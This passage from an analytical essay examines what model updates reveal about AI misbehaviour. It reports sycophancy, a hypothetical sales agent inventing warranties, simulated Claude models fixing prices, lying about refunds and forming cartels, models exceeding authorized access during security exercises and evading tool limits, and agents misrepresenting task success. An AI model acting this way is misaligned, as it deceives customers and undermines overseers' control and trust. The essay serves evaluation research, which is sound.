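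The protesters themselves mostly gave other reasons. Wu had a language model classify 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count toward two reasons:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
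| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public value and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days and found emotional attachment in about 27% and dependence on GPT-4o for work in about 13%. One person called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". In the Japanese and English comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), some people mourned GPT-4o as a friend and some complained that the new model reasoned badly.

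Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Among posts that mentioned losing the choice of model, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. That part of the protest might have followed the sudden removal of any well-liked model, whether or not its replies were flattering.

Neither study can show how common these views were. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, with an average of almost ten posts each, and everyone in both samples had chosen to use a protest hashtag. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model people were campaigning for, classified Wu's posts.

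Flattery isn't one of Wu's categories, but that is weak evidence that it didn't matter, because few people would say they want a chatbot to flatter them. Someone who writes that GPT-4o understood them may be describing its warmth or its tendency to agree with whatever they said. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that the newer models were cold and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. If that is right, users missed something else, perhaps flattery, familiarity or a sense of humor.

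Some evidence suggests that people can stay attached to a companion that flatters them less. One respondent to Lee and colleagues' survey liked GPT-5 better because the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". A proper test would vary warmth and sycophancy separately. Researchers could give people unlabeled models, including a warm one that agrees with them, a warm one that is candid, and cooler versions of both, and see which ones they go back to. The August switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 can't separate the two effects because the models differed in too many ways at once.

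### What a shutdown takes away from research

Once a provider shuts down a model, outsiders can't reverse the change or repeat an old test. For example, in March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was shutting down Codex, an early model for writing code. Researchers objected because many published results depended on Codex, and OpenAI then let them apply for continued access. That July, Narayanan and Kapoor complained in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that OpenAI kept its model snapshots for only a few months, which made reproducible research difficult.

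Notice periods are longer now, but they vary a lot:

| Model | Where | Withdrawal date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-4o snapshots | OpenAI API | January 14, 2027 | 92 days |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic API | January 5, 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic API | February 19, 2026 | 114 days |
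| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic API | January 22, 2027 | 60 days |

Anthropic gave between 60 and 62 days' notice for every Claude model whose retirement date it has announced since December 2025, close to the promised minimum. It also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2 that date is November 9, 2027, a year after its release, so a researcher can plan a study around it.

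Sixty days is plenty of time to record a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. But the record is only useful for questions that someone thought of before the model was withdrawn. A team that saves a model's answers about refunds and later wants to know whether the model also mishandled customers' addresses will have no relevant answers to check.

The loss of GPT-4o is worse than it appears from the shutdown dates, because the version people protested about never had a dated snapshot. According to Wu, OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the improvements in ChatGPT's version to a dated model.

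Sometimes a test becomes impossible even though the model is still available. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated October 21, 2026, so requests that include it return an error. Older versions of the API still accept the setting for older models but reject any non-default value for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models. A researcher who has always tested Claude at a temperature of 0.1 can't run the same test on a new model.

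Anthropic has gone further than most companies in preserving old models. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and stores the transcripts with the weights. Its reasons include the loss to users and researchers, the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences, and safety, because some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

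Keeping the weights makes a later comparison possible, but only Anthropic can run it. The company says the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi praised the commitments as beyond anything at other labs but also wanted practical access to past models. Anthropic has provided that for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it kept available after retirement to paying users of its app and to developers who ask, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company says it will grant requests liberally, but it hasn't promised similar access to other models.

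Stored weights alone wouldn't reproduce the GPT-4o that people knew in ChatGPT. OpenAI would also need to have kept the system prompt, the filters and users' stored memories.

### Llama 3.1 and 3.3

Open weights avoid much of this problem. Once Meta publishes a Llama model, anyone can download a copy, and Meta can't switch that copy off. Researchers can run the old and new versions side by side years later and examine their internal workings.

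*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 to study what changes inside a model when it becomes less sycophantic. According to Pandey, Meta built both on the same first stage of training and changed only the post-training, which makes the pair an unusually clean natural experiment.

Pandey looked at attention heads, small components that move information between the words of a text. Each of these models has 5,120 of them. Pandey ranked the heads in two ways: by how differently they responded when a user stated a wrong answer rather than the right one, and by how differently they responded to true and false statements when no user's opinion was involved. Pandey then compared the top 72 heads in each ranking, which would have about one head in common by chance.

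| Measure | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a user's false belief | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads on both lists | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Rise in agreement after removing the signal | 10.5 points | 27 points |

Sycophancy fell about tenfold, while the overlap between the lists hardly changed. The same heads seem to detect a false statement whether or not a user insists on it. The last row comes from an ablation in which Pandey removed the internal signal that distinguishes a user's wrong answer from a right one. Both versions then agreed with users more often, with a larger rise in the newer one. A plausible reading is that Llama 3.1 often detected the error but agreed anyway, and that the new post-training trained the model to use a signal it already had.

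Pandey concludes that this kind of training masks the mechanism behind sycophancy instead of removing it, so a prompt that reconnects that mechanism to the model's answers might bring the behavior back. The same distinction between capability and behavior arose with GPT-4 in 2023, but here a researcher could check by inspecting the internals of both versions.

The counts of 57 and 51 each measure overlap within one version, so they don't by themselves show that both versions used the same heads. Silencing the shared heads in a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left factual accuracy almost unchanged. Similar tests on the 70-billion-parameter models didn't show that the heads were necessary, and other parts of those models can perform the same function.

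Pandey also ran a controlled version of the experiment, training two small models to be less sycophantic and training copies of them on neutral examples for comparison. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in one model and from 52% to 28% in the other. A detector trained to spot sycophancy from the models' internal activity still identified false statements about as well as before, which supports the same conclusion.

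These results cover only single questions with a factual answer. When the models agreed with users on matters of opinion, they used many of the same heads but a different internal signal. Praise for a bad business plan, the kind of flattery that made GPT-4o notorious, may therefore work differently, and outsiders can't examine GPT-4o's weights to find out.

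## If an organization's AI agents misbehave, what does a change of model show?

Like outsiders studying ChatGPT or Grok, a company that builds its agents on GPT or Claude can't examine the model's weights. But the company does control its agents' instructions and goals, which the outsiders did not. A model update leaves those instructions and goals unchanged, and the company can change them separately at any time.

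Suppose the kitchen firm also uses an AI agent to sell ovens to restaurants by email. In the system prompt, the firm tells the agent that it is judged by the number of deals it closes. Each month a sales manager tries several versions of the prompt and keeps the one that led to the most sales, so the incentive also shapes the rest of the wording. Then an audit finds that the agent misleads customers in 10% of conversations, for example by promising a five-year warranty on an oven whose warranty lasts two years. Before the firm acts on the finding, the provider updates the model.

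### Four things that can happen next

If the misleading claims stop, the simplest explanation is that the old model was at fault. But the incentive may have contributed too, if the old model followed the line about closed deals very literally and the new one gives it less weight. The line would still be in the prompt, and the next update could bring the claims back. To test whether the incentive contributed, the firm can run the old model without that line. If the old model then makes no misleading claims, the problem required both the incentive and the model. The firm should also check that the claims have stopped, because an agent that misleads 10% of customers has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 conversations without a misleading claim.

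If the agent keeps misleading customers at the same rate after the model changes, the incentive is more likely to be the cause, because any model told to close deals might behave this way. But the old and new models may share a flaw, such as a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The firm can test this by removing the incentive while keeping the new model. If the misleading claims continue, the cause is the model or another part of the context, perhaps an old product sheet that lists the wrong warranty. If they stop, the incentive was necessary, but a different model might not have misled customers under it. Running another company's model on the original prompt would test that.

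Misconduct can also change form. For example, the agent might stop inventing warranties but start telling customers that another buyer is about to take the last oven. The incentive may be behind both claims, with the new model pursuing the same target differently. Or the old model may have been careless with facts, while the new one tends to pressure people whatever its instructions. In that case, removing the incentive won't stop it from inventing buyers. The firm should also define the harm broadly, as any false statement that makes a sale more likely, and recheck the old emails, because the old model may have invented buyers too while the auditors were looking only for warranties.

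Finally, the rate may rise, say from 10% to 20%. The update may have made the model less honest, or better at pursuing a badly chosen target, since a more capable agent can send more emails and produce more arguments. The old prompt could also be responsible, because an instruction to push hard for the sale may have been necessary with a cautious model but be far too strong for its successor. The firm can count misleading claims per email instead of per customer, then run both versions without the incentive. If they are equally honest without it, the new model is responding more strongly to the incentive and is not less honest in general.

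### How much persistence should count

Of these outcomes, persistence is the easiest to over-interpret. A provider's new model usually comes from the same company as the old one and shares much of its data and training methods, so it may well have the same fault. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If C is a fault in the context and M a fault in the model,

P(C | persists) = P(persists | C) × P(C) / [P(persists | C) × P(C) + P(persists | M) × P(M)]

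In an illustrative case, the firm initially considers a context fault and a model fault equally likely, so P(C) and P(M) are both 0.5. A context fault persists through a change of model with probability 0.9, not 1, because a new model may happen to behave well despite bad instructions. If a model fault would persist through an update from the same provider half the time, continued misbehavior raises the probability of a context fault to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or 64%. If a model fault would persist through a switch to a differently trained model only 20% of the time, the probability of a context fault rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%.

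The same numbers also give the probability of a context fault if the behavior stops:

| Replacement | Behavior persists | Behavior stops |
|---|---|---|
| Update from the same provider | 64% | 17% |
| Differently trained model | 82% | 11% |

The firm therefore learns more from a same-provider update if the behavior stops than if it persists. But the calculation includes only two explanations, and a problem caused by a bad match between model and prompt would usually disappear after an update too. The remaining 83% therefore covers both faults in the model alone and faults that required both the model and the prompt.

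If a behavior persists through many updates, the later ones can add little to the evidence from the first. Suppose half of all model faults come from something the provider does with every model, and so always survive an update, while the other half never do. If the behavior persists through the first update, that rules out the second kind of fault. Any remaining model fault is certain to persist, so seeing the behavior again after the second or tenth update is no further evidence that the context is at fault.

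Another company's model isn't a fully independent check either, because AI companies train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. In Jittham's test with hotel reviews, all six models from three companies changed between 4% and 11% of their answers when the user only asked whether they were sure. That question might make any model change some answers, or all three companies' training may have produced the same weakness. Some of the changes could also be random.

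### A shop that changed models

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had an agent run a real business, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. It ran first on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later on Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic planned these replacements and changed much else along with them, so they are useful mainly as evidence about which failures persist.

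The table draws on Anthropic's account of the first phase and on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which describes the second:

| Failure with Sonnet 3.7 | With Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Other changes that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Sold goods below cost | Loss-making weeks largely ended | Inventory system showed what each item had cost; Claudius had to research prices before quoting |
| Let customers talk it into discounts and free items | Discounts fell by about 80%, free items by half | A second agent as manager, stricter prompts, customers tired of haggling |
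| Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | No reported repeat | A tool for creating payment links |
| Claimed to be a person in a blue blazer | No reported repeat | Unclear, since Anthropic never found the cause |
| Went along with unreasonable requests | Continued | Not applicable |

The fall in discounts makes the improvement look larger than it was, because some of the leniency shifted to refunds and store credits. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up the revenue entirely. Anthropic had given Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to make it less generous. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

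The agents were still willing to go along with people after both changes of model. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the manager agent. Claudius believed it and ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. On another occasion it tried to hire someone as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

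Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training its models to be helpful, as it had suspected with Sonnet 3.7. If so, the old and new models share a flaw, which makes it hard to interpret the fact that the problems persisted. But the customers had also stayed the same, and many of them enjoyed tricking the shop. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases, and they also found ways to get things for free. That makes it less likely that Anthropic's staff were the whole problem, although the reporters had been invited to look for weaknesses.

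Seymour Cash, the agent supervising Claudius, ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large order of onions, neither agent objected, and a staff member had to tell them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. An organization that uses one copy of a model to supervise another can't count on the supervisor to catch the other copy's mistakes.

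Anthropic says required procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a customer, were among the changes that helped most. Sonnet 3.7 might also have done much better with those procedures. Running it with the later tools and instructions would show how much of the improvement came from the new models, and Anthropic could still do this because it has promised to keep the model's weights.

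### The same profit goal, one model after another

Andon Labs also runs a simulation that keeps the task much more constant. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, dealing with suppliers, prices and deliveries, and its score is the average of five runs. The goal is to end with as much money as possible, so the incentive is close to the oven agent's. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete at the same location.

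Successive Claude models behaved quite differently under this goal:

| Model | Misconduct in Andon Labs' simulations |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | Fixed prices with rivals, lied about paying refunds, used control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices |
| Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Fable 5 | Fixed prices more often, lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote, planned to make a rival dependent on it |
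| Opus 5 | Invented supplier bids, broke truces, ignored refund complaints |

The entries for the first four models come from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the one for Fable 5 from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the last from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

Price-fixing persisted from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, which could be due to the profit goal or to something the Claude models share. In the five Arena runs that Andon Labs reported with Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same goal and never accepted an offer to fix prices. Fable 5 was the only model that proposed it, and Opus 4.8 accepted. GPT-5.5 also finished ahead of Fable 5, so honesty doesn't seem to have made it lose. Five runs are few, but they suggest that the goal alone wasn't enough to cause price-fixing and that something about the Claude models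 mattered.

Dishonesty about refunds, for example, may have changed form. The lies about having paid them stopped with Opus 4.8, but Opus 5 ignored customers who complained about refunds, and those customers didn't get their money either.

Differences in ability complicate these comparisons. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 but much worse at business. It paid about thirty times as much to fraudulent suppliers and often left its machine nearly empty. A model that can't manage its stock may also be less able to carry out a scheme against a competitor. But ability can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5 finished behind Opus 4.8 in the Arena and still deceived more.

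In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 sent about six times as many messages to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but it also tried to coordinate in more than twice as large a share of its messages. The gap between 9 and 4 runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten if the models were equally inclined to form cartels.

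The reasons the models gave also make it hard to predict what they would do elsewhere. When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical action, it usually seemed worried about getting caught or punished, according to Andon Labs. Sonnet 4.5 had more often written that the action was wrong. Both kinds of reasoning lead to the same good behavior in a simulation with penalties, but a model that holds back only because of penalties may misbehave where there are none. The models also often recognized that the customers weren't real. Measuring the effect of the profit goal would require running the same models with a different goal, such as earning a modest profit while keeping customers satisfied.

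### Several Claude models in one faulty setting

If several models do the same thing in the same setting, the setting is more likely to be the cause. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) could be read as evidence of this kind. It describes four types of conduct: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

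These categories group cases by what Claude did, so two cases in the same category may have involved different tasks, tools and websites. The categories therefore don't show that several models did the same thing in one setting. For example, IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a police department a tip about a homicide. To attribute the tip to the context, we would need to know whether other models given the same task and site access had also sent tips.

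An assessment that Anthropic published in September is more useful here. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. The incidents involved four different models, but all the exercises came from the same outside partner and had the same fault. In each one, the model was told that it had no internet access when it did.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, which puts most of the blame on the context. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they reasoned with a bias toward continuing and were reckless about possible harm. For part of the evidence, Anthropic reran the models from points in the original transcripts after editing the information they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorized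 its actions. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation and put newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The setting was the same, so the difference came from the models, though the newer ones still showed the behavior. It is uncertain how far these results apply outside the simulation, because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic believes the original incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The faulty setup was therefore probably necessary for the incidents, but the choice of model strongly affected how likely they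 were.

### What to do when an update arrives

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a provider's claim that its new version is safer means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Those tests are unlikely to cover oven warranties, so the firm has to test its own agent.

If the firm uses a dated snapshot, it can keep some customers on the old version until the provider retires it. Software should assign customers to versions at random, because salespeople would send difficult ones to whichever version they trusted more. Both versions then face the same season and the same rumors, so the firm can compare them directly, without a difference-in-differences calculation. A firm that knows its agent misleads people shouldn't let it write to customers unsupervised for the sake of an experiment. An employee can check each draft before it goes out,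 and the firm can count the misleading ones.

The firm can compare the two versions without involving customers by replaying logged conversations. It gives each version the conversation up to the point where the agent had to reply, and repeats this several times with the email tool disconnected. The conversation should stop before the old model's first false claim, because the new model might otherwise build on that claim. Whoever grades the replies shouldn't know which version wrote them.

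The firm should replay a random sample of conversations, not just the ones that went wrong. Suppose the old model misleads at random in 10% of conversations, and the firm replays 50 in which it did. The old model would mislead in only about five of those 50 if the firm ran it again. So if the new model misleads in five, the drop from 50 is not evidence that the new model is better.

A replay may also look like a test to the model. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and the direction of the effect depended on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. An old and a new version may therefore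 differ in a replay because they guess differently about its purpose. If the replay and the live comparison disagree, the firm should trust the live one more.

Separately, the firm should change the incentive. It can replay the same conversations with the line about closed deals and with a neutral line in its place, on both versions. Invented results might look like this:

| Share of replies that mislead | Prompt rewards closed deals | Neutral prompt |
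|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 3% |
| New model | 6% | 2% |

The update cut misbehavior under the original prompt from 12% to 6%, but removing the incentive would have cut it to 3% even with the old model. The incentive added 9 percentage points in the old model and 4 in the new one, so its effect depended on the model. If the firm had seen only the results for the original prompt, in the left-hand column, it might have credited the provider with a fix and left the prompt unchanged.

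By the formula for comparing two rates, the firm needs to replay about 350 independent conversations per version to detect the drop from 12% to 6%. It needs about 660 for each of the four combinations to confirm that the incentive's effect shrank from 9 percentage points to 4. The firm can also add another company's model as a third row. If that model is honest under the original prompt, the firm has reason to ask its usual provider for an explanation, though the prompt may simply suit the new model less well.

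Chishti and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results would block an update. The deployer writes rules for acceptable behavior, groups its tests by type of risk, and adopts the new version only if every group passes. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format all its output correctly and produce no security violations. Separate groups keep a good average from hiding a serious failure. But they based their thresholds on intuition, and a limit of zero failures is hard to verify. An agent that misleads 3% of customers has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 of 100 independent tests. The deployer can block an update only if it uses a snapshot rather than an alias.

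Serious misconduct may be too rare for a small firm to compare between model versions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. A deployer would need about 2,300 sessions with each version to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. The kitchen firm could instead track a milder, more common behavior, such as exaggerating how much energy an oven saves, but it would have to assume that serious lies rise and fall with the exaggerations.
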